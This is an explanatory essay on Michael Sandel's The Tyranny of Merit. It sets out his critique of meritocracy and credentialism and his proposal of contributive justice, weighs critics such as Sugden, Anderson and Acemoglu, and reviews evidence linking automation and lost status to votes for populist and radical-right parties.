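# Michael Sandel's "The Tyranny of Merit" on automation, credentialism and the dignity of work

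## What the book argues about merit and college degrees

In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020; paperback with a new prologue, 2021), Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, argues that meritocracy, a system that distributes income, power and honour by merit, would do harm even if it worked exactly as its defenders hope. He thinks it has taught people with degrees to look down on people without them, and he traces part of the populist vote of 2016 to the resulting resentment. His remedy, contributive justice, is a fair chance for everyone to contribute to the common good and to win esteem for it.

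The word "meritocracy" began as a warning. The British sociologist Michael Young is usually credited with coining it, though another sociologist, Alan Fox, had used it in 1956. Young put it in the title of his 1958 satire, *The Rise of the Meritocracy*. Its narrator writes from the Britain of 2034, where intelligence tests have replaced birth as the route to power and merit means IQ plus effort. Because the people at the top have passed every test, they feel none of the doubt that once troubled aristocrats. Those at the bottom have failed so often that they come to accept the tests' judgment of them, and the story ends in revolt. Politicians later used the word as praise. Lenfield, who reviewed Sandel's book for Harvard Magazine, names Ronald Reagan, Margaret Thatcher, Bill Clinton and Tony Blair among them, and notes that Young lived to see this and was dismayed.

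### From competence to desert

Sandel accepts merit in the sense of competence. In a 2021 interview with Nils Gilman, an editor at the magazine *Noema*, he said that he wants a well-qualified surgeon and a well-qualified pilot. Meritocracy adds the moral claim that if chances are equal, the winners deserve their winnings. Valuing competence doesn't require accepting that claim. For example, a hospital can hire the best surgeon it can find without anyone supposing that the surgeon has a moral right to ten times a nurse's pay.

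Sandel rejects the claim that people deserve what their talents earn them, because those earnings depend on two kinds of luck. First, nobody earns their talents. Sandel told the New Statesman (2021) that he could practise football twenty-four hours a day and never be as good as Lionel Messi. Second, people are lucky if they live in a society that will pay for the talents they have. The book's example is the basketball player LeBron James, who earns tens of millions of dollars a year. In a passage that La Vie des idées (2021) quotes, Sandel imagines James in Renaissance Florence, where there was little demand for his skills.

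To the objection that James also trained hard, as plenty of gifted people do not, Sandel gives an answer borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that the capacity for effort also depends on family and circumstances for which nobody can claim credit. In *Is Meritocracy Just?*, a mostly critical review, Plattner (2021) doubts that many people will accept this argument. He recalls the joke that President George H. W. Bush was born on third base and thought he had hit a triple. Sandel's view would also fault a man who really did hit the triple and thought he deserved to be on third base, and most Americans would see nothing wrong with that man's belief.

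The argument from effort may also undermine Sandel's own remedy, which depends on people earning esteem for useful work. If nobody can take credit for working hard, it is not clear how anybody earns that esteem. In his introduction, Sandel makes a milder claim, that success is never *solely* a person's own doing, because parents, teachers and good fortune contributed to it. This claim is much easier to accept, and it still gives winners a reason to feel grateful, which is most of what Sandel needs.

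### Why a fair contest would not help

Most complaints about meritocracy are that it is rigged. Sandel opens with an example, the American admissions scandal of 2019, in which federal prosecutors charged thirty-three wealthy parents with cheating to get their children into elite universities. William Singer, the consultant who ran the scheme, called it the "side door", cheaper and surer than the "back door" of a large donation. Commentators of every party agreed that students should come in by the front door, on merit. Sandel points out that money helps there too. Scores on the SAT, the standard admissions test, closely track family income, and more than two-thirds of students in the Ivy League, a group of old and prestigious universities, come from the richest fifth of families. But he is more interested in the fact that most of the parents hid the scheme from their children. They could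 have set up trust funds if they had only wanted to make their children rich, but they were paying for the honour that comes with getting in on one's own.

Sandel then imagines a perfectly fair contest. The winners could tell themselves that everyone had the same chance, and the losers would have nobody else to blame. A fairer contest would therefore produce more hubris among the winners and more humiliation among the losers.

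This is a claim about psychology, and it does not follow from the claim about desert, because winners can be arrogant or gracious whether or not they deserve what they have. Plattner objects that the well-off tend to have inflated notions of their own merits in any modern society, that competition for places at top colleges was already intense by the early 1960s, and that Sandel himself describes his "staunch meritocrat" students as generous with their time. Lenfield, the first in the family to go to college, found more guilt about privilege than arrogance among fellow students at Harvard. Sandel's own impression, from decades of teaching, is that students have grown surer that they earned their places. None of these observations is systematic, and the question of elite students' attitudes in particular remains open.

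### Hayek and Rawls

Like Sandel, Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist and champion of free markets, denied that markets pay people what they deserve. He distinguished a person's moral merit from the value of what that person sells, which depends on what other people happen to want, and held that markets reward value. Hayek defended markets because they leave people free, and he used the distinction to argue against redistribution. If pay was never a reward for virtue, a banker's pay can't be faulted for exceeding the banker's virtue. Rawls started from much the same premise but supported redistribution. He argued that because the distribution of talent is morally arbitrary, inequalities are just only when they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

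Hayek and Rawls both knew that they were contradicting common sense. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Sandel cites Hayek's admission that giving up merit may seem "strange and even shocking", and remarks that the popular belief that people morally deserve what they earn outlived both theories and even grew stronger. He explains this partly by arguing that the winners can still find something to be proud of under either theory. A rich man who accepts Hayek's theory cannot call himself virtuous, but he can still say that his income measures the value of what he does for others, which is nearly as flattering. Under Rawls's principles, nobody morally deserves high pay, but people are entitled to it if they were promised it under fair rules. Sandel doubts that this distinction would do much to restrain the pride of those who get well-paid jobs or to console those who do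 not.

Sandel is harder on some later egalitarians. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote of "the great injustice of the smart and the dumb", and Sandel thinks the phrase confirms what populists suspect about liberal elites. A hostile reviewer at Mises Wire quotes the passage at length to show the "wackiness" of Sandel's position. One phrase is thin evidence about a school of thought. The point against Hayek is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's tone. A theory that equates market price with contribution implies that high earners contribute most.

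### Credentialism and the sorting machine

Rewarding people by merit requires a way to measure it, and in the United States that task fell to the universities. Sandel calls higher education a "sorting machine". According to The Christian Century's summary of the chapter, he traces it to James Bryant Conant, the Harvard president who pressed in the 1940s for admission by merit instead of wealth and connections. Conant's reform did little to mix social classes. Sandel told Gilman that at the hundred or so most selective colleges, 70 percent of students come from the richest quarter of families and 3 percent from the poorest quarter.

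Credentialism means treating a college degree as the measure of a person's worth or fitness for a decent job, and looking down on people without one. Sandel calls it the last acceptable prejudice, and he thinks politicians of both parties spread it while trying to be encouraging. He calls their message the "rhetoric of rising", the promise that anyone who works hard and gets an education can move up. Bill Clinton told workers that what they earned would depend on what they learned. Barack Obama used the phrase "you can make it if you try" more than 140 times as president.

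Sandel (2022), in *Meritocracy, education, and the civic project*, a reply to his critics, writes that this message consoles people by promising that effort will be rewarded, but also insults those who did not rise by implying that if they have no degree and are struggling, the failure must be theirs. Nearly two-thirds of Americans have no four-year degree, so on Sandel's reading a slogan meant to give hope implied a judgement on most of the people who heard it. James Clyburn, the South Carolina congressman whose endorsement rescued Joe Biden's campaign in 2020, made a similar complaint. He said he hated to hear candidates say that families needed to be able to send their children to college, because he knew people who wanted to be electricians, plumbers and barbers.

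The federal government also favors college in its spending. In the 2021 interview, Sandel said it spent $149 billion helping people go to college and about $1.3 billion on vocational and technical training, a ratio of more than a hundred to one. The real gap is probably smaller, since federal student aid also pays for vocational courses at community colleges, but college would still receive far more unless the correction were very large.

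Sandel proposes a lottery for the most selective universities. Admissions officers would first remove applicants who are not qualified to do well in the courses, then draw the entering class by lot from the rest, weighting the draw if they want to ensure diversity. His practical reason is that no committee can tell which of tens of thousands of excellent eighteen-year-olds will write the great American novel. His moral reason is that a draw would make luck's role in admission visible to parents and students. Merit would still count, but as a threshold for entering the draw. How much the lottery would relieve the pressure on teenagers depends on where a university sets that threshold, because they would still have to compete to meet it. Sandel told Stephens in *The Limits of Meritocracy* that it is a mistake to think any admissions policy can be the main way of dealing with inequality.

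Lenfield thinks the emphasis on degrees is misplaced. Plumbers and dental hygienists have licences and credentials too. Meat processors, housecleaners and fast-food workers face the worst disrespect, and a Harvard degree would not protect them from it, because people would only ask why a Harvard graduate was working at McDonald's. If that is right, much of what Sandel calls credentialism is contempt for certain jobs, and sending fewer or more people to college would not change that.

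### How graduates rate people without degrees

Psychologists have tested whether graduates really look down on the less educated. In *Educationism and the irony of meritocracy*, Kuppens, Spears and colleagues (2018) report seven studies from Britain, the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands. They began by asking students at Cardiff and Groningen to rate how warmly they felt towards various groups on a scale from 0 to 100. In all three samples, one British, one Dutch and one mostly German, the students rated highly educated people 16 to 20 points above less educated people. Overall, this gap was about as large as their preference for their own nationality.

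Students have not yet graduated, so the researchers put the same kind of question to 448 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These were the average ratings:

| Participants' own education | Number | Warmth towards less educated people | Warmth towards highly educated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 40 | 62.8 | 69.2 |
| Some college, no degree | 111 | 52.9 | 68.4 |
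| Two-year degree | 48 | 53.3 | 68.1 |
| Four-year degree | 174 | 43.8 | 71.6 |
| Postgraduate degree | 75 | 49.2 | 74.2 |

The gap is widest among people with four-year degrees, at nearly 28 points. People with a high-school education or less did not favour their own group. If anything, they leaned the other way, though with only forty people the difference could be chance. This result is unusual because psychologists usually find that low-status groups prefer themselves more strongly than high-status groups do. It fits Sandel's claim that the losers come to share the winners' opinion of them.

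A less direct test gave weaker results. Kuppens and colleagues showed 432 people in Britain and 835 in the United States short descriptions of invented people and asked how much they liked them. Graduates preferred the educated characters, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and only if they identified strongly with their own educational group. The least educated participants liked the educated and less educated characters equally. The characters' jobs also differed. One educated character was a doctor and one less educated character was a convenience-store clerk, so the experiment cannot separate prejudice about degrees from prejudice about jobs, a distinction that Lenfield draws.

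In the later studies, participants held less educated people more responsible for their situation than they held poor or working-class people, and those who believed more strongly in meritocracy assigned more blame. Sandel's argument depends on this link between meritocratic belief and blame. However, the link is a correlation, and people inclined to blame others may find meritocracy appealing.

### Brighouse's objection

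The political philosopher Harry Brighouse, who does not defend meritocracy either, questions Sandel's picture of a perfect one. According to Sandel, Brighouse argues that a society in which everyone had an equal chance to develop and use their talents would have few inequalities of income and wealth. Such a society would be attractive as a matter of justice, whether or not the winners deserved anything, and the line between winners and losers would matter little.

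Sandel calls this observation intriguing, but replies that people can seek real equality of opportunity for reasons unrelated to merit, and that doing so does not commit them to saying that those who succeed deserve their success. This reply preserves his case against desert but somewhat weakens his case about hubris and humiliation. His thought experiment made the contest fair and left the prizes as unequal as they are now. If Brighouse is right that a fair contest would also reduce that inequality, then the winners in a perfect meritocracy would have much less to be proud of and the losers much less to be ashamed of. The harm Sandel describes would then come from the belief in desert combined with large inequality, more than from the belief alone.

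## Contributive justice and the dignity of work

Sandel's remedy, contributive justice, concerns esteem as well as income. He wants it in addition to distributive justice, which is fairness in who gets income, wealth and other goods. He makes the case in the last main chapter of *The Tyranny of Merit*, which The Atlantic excerpted in September 2020. Sandel (2020) argues in *What Liberals Get Wrong About Work* that liberals have offered working people a fairer share of economic growth, but many working people want the esteem that comes from producing what others need even more. He cites no survey for this claim.

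A society could distribute money fairly and still distribute esteem unfairly, as Sandel and Acemoglu discuss in *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market* (2026). Sandel imagines a country whose taxes and safety net most people would call fair, but where the richest get far more prestige than their work warrants, and teachers and caregivers get far less. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, adds that taking half of what technology billionaires earn would not stop them from thinking they are superior. Praise can also come without money. During the pandemic, people called grocery clerks and nurse assistants "essential workers", but then, Sandel says, everyone went back to business as usual.

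### Two conceptions of the common good

Sandel thinks policymakers overlook contribution because they hold a consumerist conception of the common good. On this view, the common good consists of satisfying consumers' preferences, mainly through economic growth. Market wages measure contribution, since people who earn more must be producing more of what consumers want. Adam Smith wrote that consumption is the sole purpose of production, John Maynard Keynes agreed, and so do most economists today.

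Sandel prefers a civic conception, in which citizens must examine their preferences and deliberate about which ends are worth serving. He holds that people's most important economic role is as producers, because producing is how they develop their abilities, meet their fellow citizens' needs and win esteem. A job's value then depends on the importance of the ends it serves, and its wage does not determine that value.

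Sandel's example is Walter White, the hero of the television series *Breaking Bad*, who gives up teaching high-school chemistry to make methamphetamine. White earns millions, and nobody would say that his contribution to society grew with his income. This is an easy case, though, because a defender of the consumerist conception can agree about White. Economists already count the harm a product does to others against its value.

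Legal jobs are harder to judge. Sandel ranks health care morally above running slot machines, yet a casino mogul may earn thousands of times more than a nurse. In *Markets, merit and the dignity of labour*, the economist Robert Sugden (2022) argues that this comparison repeats an old confusion about diamonds and water. Water matters far more than diamonds, but one more litre is worth very little to someone who already has plenty. Similarly, he argues, health care as a whole matters more than gambling, but one more day's work in a hospital may not do more good than one more day of the same work in a casino. He is right that nobody can judge a job's worth by the importance of its industry. But wages are still a doubtful measure, because what people will pay for something depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need it.

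### Where the idea comes from

Sandel presents contributive justice as the recovery of an old idea. Aristotle held that people flourish by developing and using their abilities. American republicans, meaning believers in self-government, taught that certain kinds of work formed the virtues citizens need, first farming, then the craftsman's trade, and later free labor in general. Sandel takes from Catholic social teaching the idea that people are most fully human when they contribute to the common good and win esteem for it. In a 1986 letter that Sugden quotes, the US Catholic bishops used the word "contributive" for people's duty to take an active part in society and society's duty to make that possible.

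Sandel's modern examples both date from 1968. Martin Luther King Jr. told striking sanitation workers in Memphis that "all labor has dignity" and that the person who picks up the garbage matters as much as the physician, because without that work diseases would spread. Robert F. Kennedy, then running for president, spoke of jobs that let a man say he helped build his country. These speeches fit Sandel's purpose better than Aristotle does, since Aristotle thought manual work left people unfit for citizenship.

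The philosopher Paul Gomberg had already given the term a more radical meaning in a 2007 book. *How To Make Opportunity Equal*, Goodin's review of the book, summarizes Gomberg's argument that justice concerns what people are able to do more than what they get. As long as some people do all the interesting work and others all the boring work, they cannot have equal chances to develop complex abilities and win esteem for using them. Gomberg therefore wants everyone to share the routine labor, and doubts that this is possible under capitalism. Sandel asks for less, since he would give the hospital cleaner better pay and more respect but leave them cleaning all day.

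Sandel admits that contributive justice is not neutral about how people should live. This worries Timothy Taylor, who writes the Conversable Economist blog. Taylor suspects that for many people a job is just a paycheck and the most important parts of life happen elsewhere. He also wants to know who decides what counts as a contribution, and he argues that the US economy would not have developed if the country had protected the dignity of farm work a century ago so fully that nothing needed to change. Sandel could accept the point about paychecks and keep most of his argument, because people who care little about their jobs may still mind being despised for doing them.

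### Wage subsidies and taxes on finance

Sandel offers a few policies as illustrations, describing each as distributive in its mechanism but contributive in its rationale. One comes from Oren Cass, who advised the Republican Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. Cass's *The Case for the Wage Subsidy* argues that work has social value for workers, their families and their communities, and that governments should pay for it where the labor market does not provide enough. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, a free-market group that opposes the plan, quotes Cass's worked example, in which an hour of someone's work is worth $9 to an employer, but the worker will not take the job for less than $12. Cass sets a target wage of $15 and has the government pay half the $6 gap between the market wage and the target. The $3 subsidy raises the worker's pay to $12, which is enough for them to take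 the job. For a year of full-time work, the subsidy is about $6,000.

The government could send the same $6,000 to a poor household whether or not anyone in it worked. Cass's payment is contributive because people earn it by the hour and receive it in their pay. The existing American equivalent, the earned income tax credit, arrives once a year after people file their taxes. Glasner and Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, say this makes it feel like a handout. Their more generous plan sets the target at $16 and has the government pay 80 percent of the gap, so the worker on $9 would take home $14.60. But if the employer then raised the wage to $11, the worker would gain only 40 cents an hour, compared with a dollar under Cass's formula. Both plans would reduce the value of a raise, which is one of the main ways an employer recognizes good work.

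Glasner and Ozimek also want the subsidy to be indistinguishable from the rest of the wage in the paycheck. Sandel wants such measures to send a public message about the value of work, which a payment nobody notices would not do.

Sandel's example of a clear message is European wage support during the pandemic. He reports that Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands covered 75 to 90 percent of wages at companies that did not lay off workers, while the United States offered unemployment insurance. Even where the money was similar, the European workers kept their jobs. The contrast was less sharp than he makes it, because Congress also lent money to small businesses and forgave the loans if they kept paying their staff.

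Sandel's last illustration is a proposal to reduce or even abolish the payroll tax and tax consumption, wealth and financial transactions instead. A more modest step would be to fund a partial cut with a tax on high-speed trading. He argues that finance is the clearest example of how much rewards can differ from contribution. Its employees earn 70 percent more than comparably qualified workers elsewhere, and Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, estimated that only 15 percent of financial flows in advanced economies go into new productive enterprises. Sandel sees taxing speculation instead of wages as a way for a society to show which activities it honors.

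Acemoglu agrees that spending billions to beat the market by a millisecond is wasteful, but sees no clear line between productive and unproductive finance. Mortgage-backed securities, for example, served speculators before the 2008 crash but also directed money towards home ownership. His doubts are a reason to prefer the modest version of the tax. But the more that version discourages trading, the less revenue it raises for cutting the payroll tax.

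Sugden points out that none of this requires a new theory of justice. The earned income tax credit dates from Gerald Ford's presidency, and Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton, whom Sandel blames for spreading faith in markets, both expanded it. Economists have long debated taxes on financial transactions in terms of market efficiency. The contributive rationale matters more when two policies provide similar amounts of money, as when a government must choose between keeping people in their jobs and supporting them once they are unemployed.

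### Scholz's campaign for respect

The idea had its greatest political success in Germany. Olaf Scholz was preparing to run for chancellor for the Social Democratic Party (SPD), which had been losing working-class voters for years. Sandel told Gilman that Scholz's staff contacted him to say Scholz had read the book and wanted to discuss it in public. *Michael Sandel interview* (Eaton, 2021) dates the dialogue to December 2020, when the SPD was far behind in the polls. The NZ Herald describes an hour-long video call about why workers were leaving center-left parties for populists.

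Scholz then campaigned on the slogan "Respekt für Dich" ("Respect for you"), and Social Europe's *How Olaf Scholz won Germany* lists Sandel among the inspirations for the party's program. Scholz complained that professionals who believed they were self-made withheld respect from "those who actually keep the show on the road". He also promised a higher minimum wage and, as chancellor, raised it to €12 an hour in October 2022.

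Sandel's book may have strengthened a conviction that Scholz already held. In his London School of Economics lecture, *Some Thoughts on Meritocracy and the Causes of the Present Discontents*, Scholz (2026) traced his choice of theme to a newspaper article that Michael Young wrote shortly before his death in 2002, asking Tony Blair to stop praising meritocracy. Scholz mentioned Sandel as one of several later writers who built on Young.

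The SPD came first in September 2021 with 25.7 percent of the vote, then fell to 16.4 percent in February 2025, its worst result in a national election since the Second World War. Neither result shows whether Sandel is right. Robinet-Borgomano (2021), in *Chancellor Olaf Scholz?*, attributes the victory partly to the mistakes of the SPD's main rivals, and the paper *From zero to hero?* credits luck as well as sound strategy. By 2025 voters were judging a government that had been through an energy crisis and whose three-party coalition had collapsed over the budget. A useful test would have to establish whether the people who moved to the SPD in 2021 and later left it were the ones who felt disrespected. Even that would show only whether talk of respect wins votes, not whether Sandel's policies are just, since a just policy may be unpopular.

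### Can anyone rank contributions?

Sugden mainly objects that matching rewards to the true value of people's work makes no sense. He imagines two equally good cleaners, Rosie, who works in a hospital, and Sally, who works in a casino hotel. If the worth of a job depends on the ends it serves, Rosie's work is more admirable than Sally's, and Sugden cannot see how telling Sally so would support her dignity. Another of his examples is Ahmed, an Uber driver who often cannot know why his passengers are travelling. Their willingness to pay is his only evidence that he is meeting a need.

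Sugden infers that Sandel thinks pay should follow true contribution, though he concedes that Sandel never says so outright. Sandel's 2022 reply to other critics supports the inference, because he wrote there that citizens should deliberate about whose contributions matter most and how to reward them. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that nobody deserves what their talents earn. Rosie may work at the hospital only because it had a vacancy that week, and if luck undermines the banker's claim to a bonus, it also undermines Rosie's claim to rank above Sally. Sandel appears not to have answered Sugden in print.

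A more modest version of Sandel's view would avoid the problem. Citizens could agree that all useful work should bring a decent living and ordinary respect, and discourage a few activities that do very little good, without ranking everything in between. Sandel's policies require no more than this. Sugden observes that Cass's subsidy would pay Rosie and Sally the same. But this version is close to Sugden's own position that everyone able to work should have some way to earn a decent living by it.

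Sugden also denies that the dignity of labor is opposed to market values. He grew up in Middlesbrough, a steel town in the north-east of England, where people were proud that a local firm had built the Sydney Harbour Bridge. Their pride came from being chosen by Australians, as customers choose a supplier, and not from helping to build their own country. Wages also matter to dignity, because people who have earned their money can deal with a shopkeeper as equals, while those who depend on a food bank may feel humiliated. This is a good argument against Sandel's sharp contrast between producers and consumers, since nobody can meet a need unless somebody else consumes the product. It is less reassuring for a town whose customers have gone elsewhere, and Sugden agrees that Middlesbrough lost much of its dignity when its industries collapsed.

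Acemoglu fears that if markets do not decide what a contribution is worth, intellectual elites will. Governments heavily subsidize opera, whose audience is mostly wealthy and well educated, but not heavy metal, which came out of working-class pubs. Sandel replied that citizens should be the judges in a democracy, and that elites should certainly not be the only ones. He thinks citizens could begin at the top of the economy, by debating the rules on stock buybacks and the lower tax rates on capital gains.

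In this reply, Sandel says who should decide but not how to keep elites from deciding anyway. The governments that subsidize opera, for example, are elected. Sandel himself complains that college graduates now hold nearly all the seats in Congress and the state legislatures, so a debate there about the value of different jobs would be mostly among graduates. He has called for new forums where citizens could deliberate, but he did not describe them to Acemoglu in detail.

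### Power and redistribution

In *The Broken System*, her review for The Nation, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson accepts nearly all of Sandel's diagnosis and calls his critique of meritocracy compelling. But she finds his remedies weak because he blames educated liberals and says little about employers. Business owners and managers, she argues, broke unions, outsourced jobs, replaced regular staff with temporary workers and ended company pensions. A subsidy that partly makes up for low wages leaves all of this in place. She also faults Sandel for neglecting immigrant workers and the unpaid care of children and relatives, which is as much a contribution to the common good as any paid job.

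Anderson argues that workers get respect when they have the power to demand it, so she wants stronger unions and worker representatives on company boards. Cass's own figures support her case. He concedes that an employer might respond to the subsidy by cutting the $9 wage to $8. The government would then pay $3.50, and the worker would take home $11.50 instead of $12. Cass says studies of existing tax credits suggest that workers keep roughly 75 percent of the benefit. A worker's share probably depends on bargaining power, which a wage subsidy does little to increase.

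Sandel does not seem to have replied to Anderson, but he has since moved towards her position. In Harvard Gazette's *Seething populist anger and lessons for U.S. in German elections* (2022), he said that any serious attempt to renew the dignity of work would need to strengthen collective bargaining, including for gig workers. Germany is a caution to both of them, because its populist right has grown even though it has long had workers' representatives on the boards of large companies and the strong system of vocational training that Sandel admires.

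The sociologist Jonathan Mijs raised a simpler objection. By Sandel's account, Mijs thinks Sandel wants to change the terms of public discussion instead of redistributing income and wealth. Sandel calls this a misreading, saying that any attempt to deal with inequality requires redistribution and that he claims only that redistribution is not enough. The policies support his reply, since Cass put the cost of his subsidy at roughly $200 billion and a tax on trading would take money from finance. But by Sugden's count, Sandel gives concrete proposals fewer than eight of the book's 227 pages, and he offers them as examples for debate, so a reader could finish the chapter without knowing how much redistribution he wants.

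## Whether globalization, automation and lost status explain workers' resentment

Sandel believes that working people have lost esteem as well as income, and that this helps explain why so many of them voted for Brexit and for Donald Trump in 2016. In the first chapter of his book, he compares this explanation with two more familiar ones. The first is bigotry among white working-class men, who feared losing their place at the top of society to immigrants, minorities and women. The second is bewilderment at rapid change. On this view, employers had moved jobs to low-wage countries or given them to robots, and workers who missed the stable careers of the past lashed out at immigrants, free trade and elites. They did not realize that they were railing against "forces as unalterable as the weather", and what they needed was job training.

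Sandel finds some truth in both explanations but thinks they excuse politicians too easily. In his account, working people lost ground because of how the main parties had governed for forty years. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher trusted markets to serve the public good, and Bill Clinton, Tony Blair and Gerhard Schröder softened that approach but kept it. Clinton's administration joined Republicans in promoting trade agreements and deregulating finance, and most of the benefits went to people at the top. After the crash of 2008, Barack Obama bailed out the banks without holding them accountable. Leaders presented such choices as technical matters for experts and implied that critics of free trade were closed-minded.

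Sandel links meritocracy to workers' resentment through the rhetoric of rising, which implied that people who lost out had only themselves to blame. He claims that political choices led workers to lose jobs and pay, and that the meritocratic story about those losses turned hardship into humiliation. The second claim is more distinctive but much harder to test, because people who lose a good job usually lose income and standing together. Sandel doesn't think humiliation explains every vote. In the 2021 prologue, he writes that some Trump voters were well-off Republicans who liked the tax cuts, and that Trump's hostility to elites was "entangled with racism".

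Sandel writes far more about globalization than about automation in the book. In the first chapter, robots appear only in his summary of the view he is criticizing. In the prologue, he blames globalization for shortages of surgical masks and good jobs, and does not mention automation. In the Atlantic excerpt, he mentions robots once, in a list of workers' worries. The difference matters because his charge against politicians is easier to make about trade, since governments sign trade agreements but did not vote to replace workers with machines. In these passages, he does not address whether societies can also choose the direction of technology.

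### What happened to wages

Sandel reports that the "college premium", the gap in earnings between college and high-school graduates, doubled over four decades. Income per person in the United States has risen 85 percent since 1979, yet white men without a four-year degree earn less, after inflation, than they did then. The comparison is a little unfair, because more men now finish college and those without degrees are a smaller and probably less advantaged group than in 1979. But the contrast is too large for this change to explain fully. The figures do not show whether trade, technology or something else was responsible.

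In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tried to measure how much automation contributed to US wage inequality. They divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as sex, age and education, and estimated how heavily each group had depended on routine tasks in industries that later automated quickly. The groups that lost the most tasks to machines fell furthest behind in pay. This pattern accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the change in the US wage structure from 1980 to 2016.

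"Wage structure" means differences in average pay between groups, so the estimate leaves out growing inequality within each group. Acemoglu and Restrepo also had to infer automation partly from the falling share of an industry's income that went to its workers, and their measure includes some offshoring. They found that the decline of unions played only a small role. This poses a problem for Elizabeth Anderson's view, which blames employers' power over workers, though economists still debate the question.

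The effects of automation and education on wages are hard to separate. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) compares wage trends across occupations and attributes about a quarter of the apparent effect of automation to changes in the wage premium for education. The paper's preferred estimates do not subtract that quarter, and doing so may be a mistake, because machines that take over routine work can themselves make a degree more valuable. Even if it were subtracted, automation would remain a major cause of unequal pay. Sandel's emphasis on trade agreements therefore looks misplaced as an account of wages. His claim about humiliation could still hold, because a worker replaced by a robot could hear the same advice to go to college as one whose factory moved to Mexico.

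### Robots and votes for the radical right

Lower wages need not push workers to the right, since they could have voted for left-wing parties that promised to redistribute income. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Voters' current occupations could be a misleading measure of their exposure to robots, because a man who had lost his assembly-line job and now drove a taxi would seem to be under no threat. The study instead estimated which jobs people like him would probably have held before robots spread. It then combined those probabilities with a score for how easily each job could be automated and with the pace at which his country was adopting robots.

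Bocconi University in Milan, where the three are professors, reports as the main result that people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. This is a large difference, because average support in the sample was only about 5 percent. More exposed people were also more pessimistic about their economic situation, less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy.

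A country may install robots quickly for reasons that also affect its elections, such as a slump that pushes firms to cut costs. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier version of the study, therefore predicts each country's robot adoption from the pace in other countries, which the country's own politics should not influence. Exposure to automation still increased support for the radical right. It also weakened people's sense that they could affect politics, which resembles the disempowerment Sandel describes.

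Anelli and colleagues found that the result held after they controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, globalization and the feeling that one's status was under threat. This is less helpful to Sandel, because automation seems to influence some voters through something other than lost status, most likely economic insecurity. Survey measures of status are rough, however, and may miss some of the injury Sandel has in mind. The researchers also found that automation interacts with the other factors they controlled for, so the economic and cultural explanations do not exclude each other.

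Their measure is a probability calculated from a person's background, not a record of who lost a job. It also covers industrial robots, so it offers little evidence about software that does office work. The researchers describe the rise of the radical right as an "inherently multi-causal phenomenon", of which they have documented one part. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says he suspects workers turned right partly because unions had declined. If he is correct, Anderson's emphasis on unions may explain the votes better than it explains the wages.

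Competition from imports ruined whole industrial districts, while firms that adopt robots tend to prosper. Colantone finds some comfort in this difference, because it leaves money to redistribute. On Sandel's view, redistribution would not be enough to restore the esteem workers have lost.

### Felt status

Sandel relies mostly on observation to show that workers have lost esteem. He notes that working-class fathers in television comedies, from Archie Bunker to Homer Simpson, are usually buffoons. He also quotes the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, who described how it feels not to recognize yourself in the way others see you. These examples make his claim plausible, but they cannot show how many people feel this way or how those people vote.

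Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, used an international survey that asks people to place themselves on a ten-step ladder of social position. Across fifteen European countries in 2009, people who placed themselves lower were more likely to have voted for the populist right. With occupation, education, income and employment held constant, the predicted probability of such a vote was about 6 percent at medium-high status and about 11 percent at medium-low status. Because of those controls, this is some of the best evidence for Sandel's view that esteem matters apart from money.

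The researchers also tracked where people in twelve developed democracies placed themselves on the ladder over time. In ten of these countries, men aged 30 to 65 without a college education placed themselves lower, relative to the national average, around 2014 than around 1990. Some of the sharpest falls came between 2009 and 2014. That timing is equally consistent with Sandel's account of anger over the bank bailouts and with an explanation based on economic hardship.

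In all twelve countries, the self-rated status of women without a college education rose relative to that of similar men, and by 2014 it was higher than the men's in five, including the United States and Germany. These women heard the same message about going to college, so if that message were the main reason men lost status, women should have lost about as much. Gidron and Hall point instead to women's entry into paid work and to wider support for gender equality, and suggest that some men felt lower because women had risen. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) likewise stresses that being white and being male confer less status than they used to. This is close to the explanation from bigotry that Sandel considers incomplete, although a man can feel the loss of status without hating anyone.

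Gidron and Hall describe a cultural change that could support Sandel's argument. Working men used to take pride in working hard and finishing the job, but society now places more value on skills and entrepreneurship. A conference paper by Gidron and Hall (2017) comes closer to testing Sandel's claim about credentialism. It reports that people with little education or income are more likely to feel marginalized in countries where inequality is high or where many people go to college. One would expect this if the spread of degrees makes it more shameful to lack one. But these countries also differ in many other ways, and people who feel marginalized may also abstain or vote for the radical left.

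The ladder has other weaknesses as evidence. Gidron and Hall warn that their associations cannot establish causation, and they had no survey that followed the same people from year to year. Some voters may feel low in status because a populist has told them that elites despise them. Gidron and Hall could compare groups' loss of status with their later votes in only four countries, with small samples. The survey also has no question about who respondents think is looking down on them, so they could have graduates, employers or nobody in particular in mind.

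### Mijs and the belief in hard work

Jonathan Mijs agrees with Sandel that meritocracy makes inequality look deserved, but he doubts that resentment of meritocracy put Trump in office. According to Sandel's 2022 reply, Mijs cites surveys showing that working-class people in the United States and Britain have become more likely in recent decades to say that hard work determines who gets ahead. Mijs argues that they are therefore unlikely to be rebelling against meritocracy, and he traces their anger to a broader "broken promise of equality" in liberal democracies. He thinks the belief in hard work has grown because rich and poor now live further apart, so working people do not see how large the inequality is.

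Sandel accepts the survey data but rejects this explanation of them. If people live too far from the rich to notice that meritocracy has broken its promises, he asks, how do they notice that the promise of equality has been broken? This is a fair criticism. His own explanation is that the rhetoric of rising both consoles and insults people. The consolation may become more attractive as inequality grows, while the insult feeds resentment of elites.

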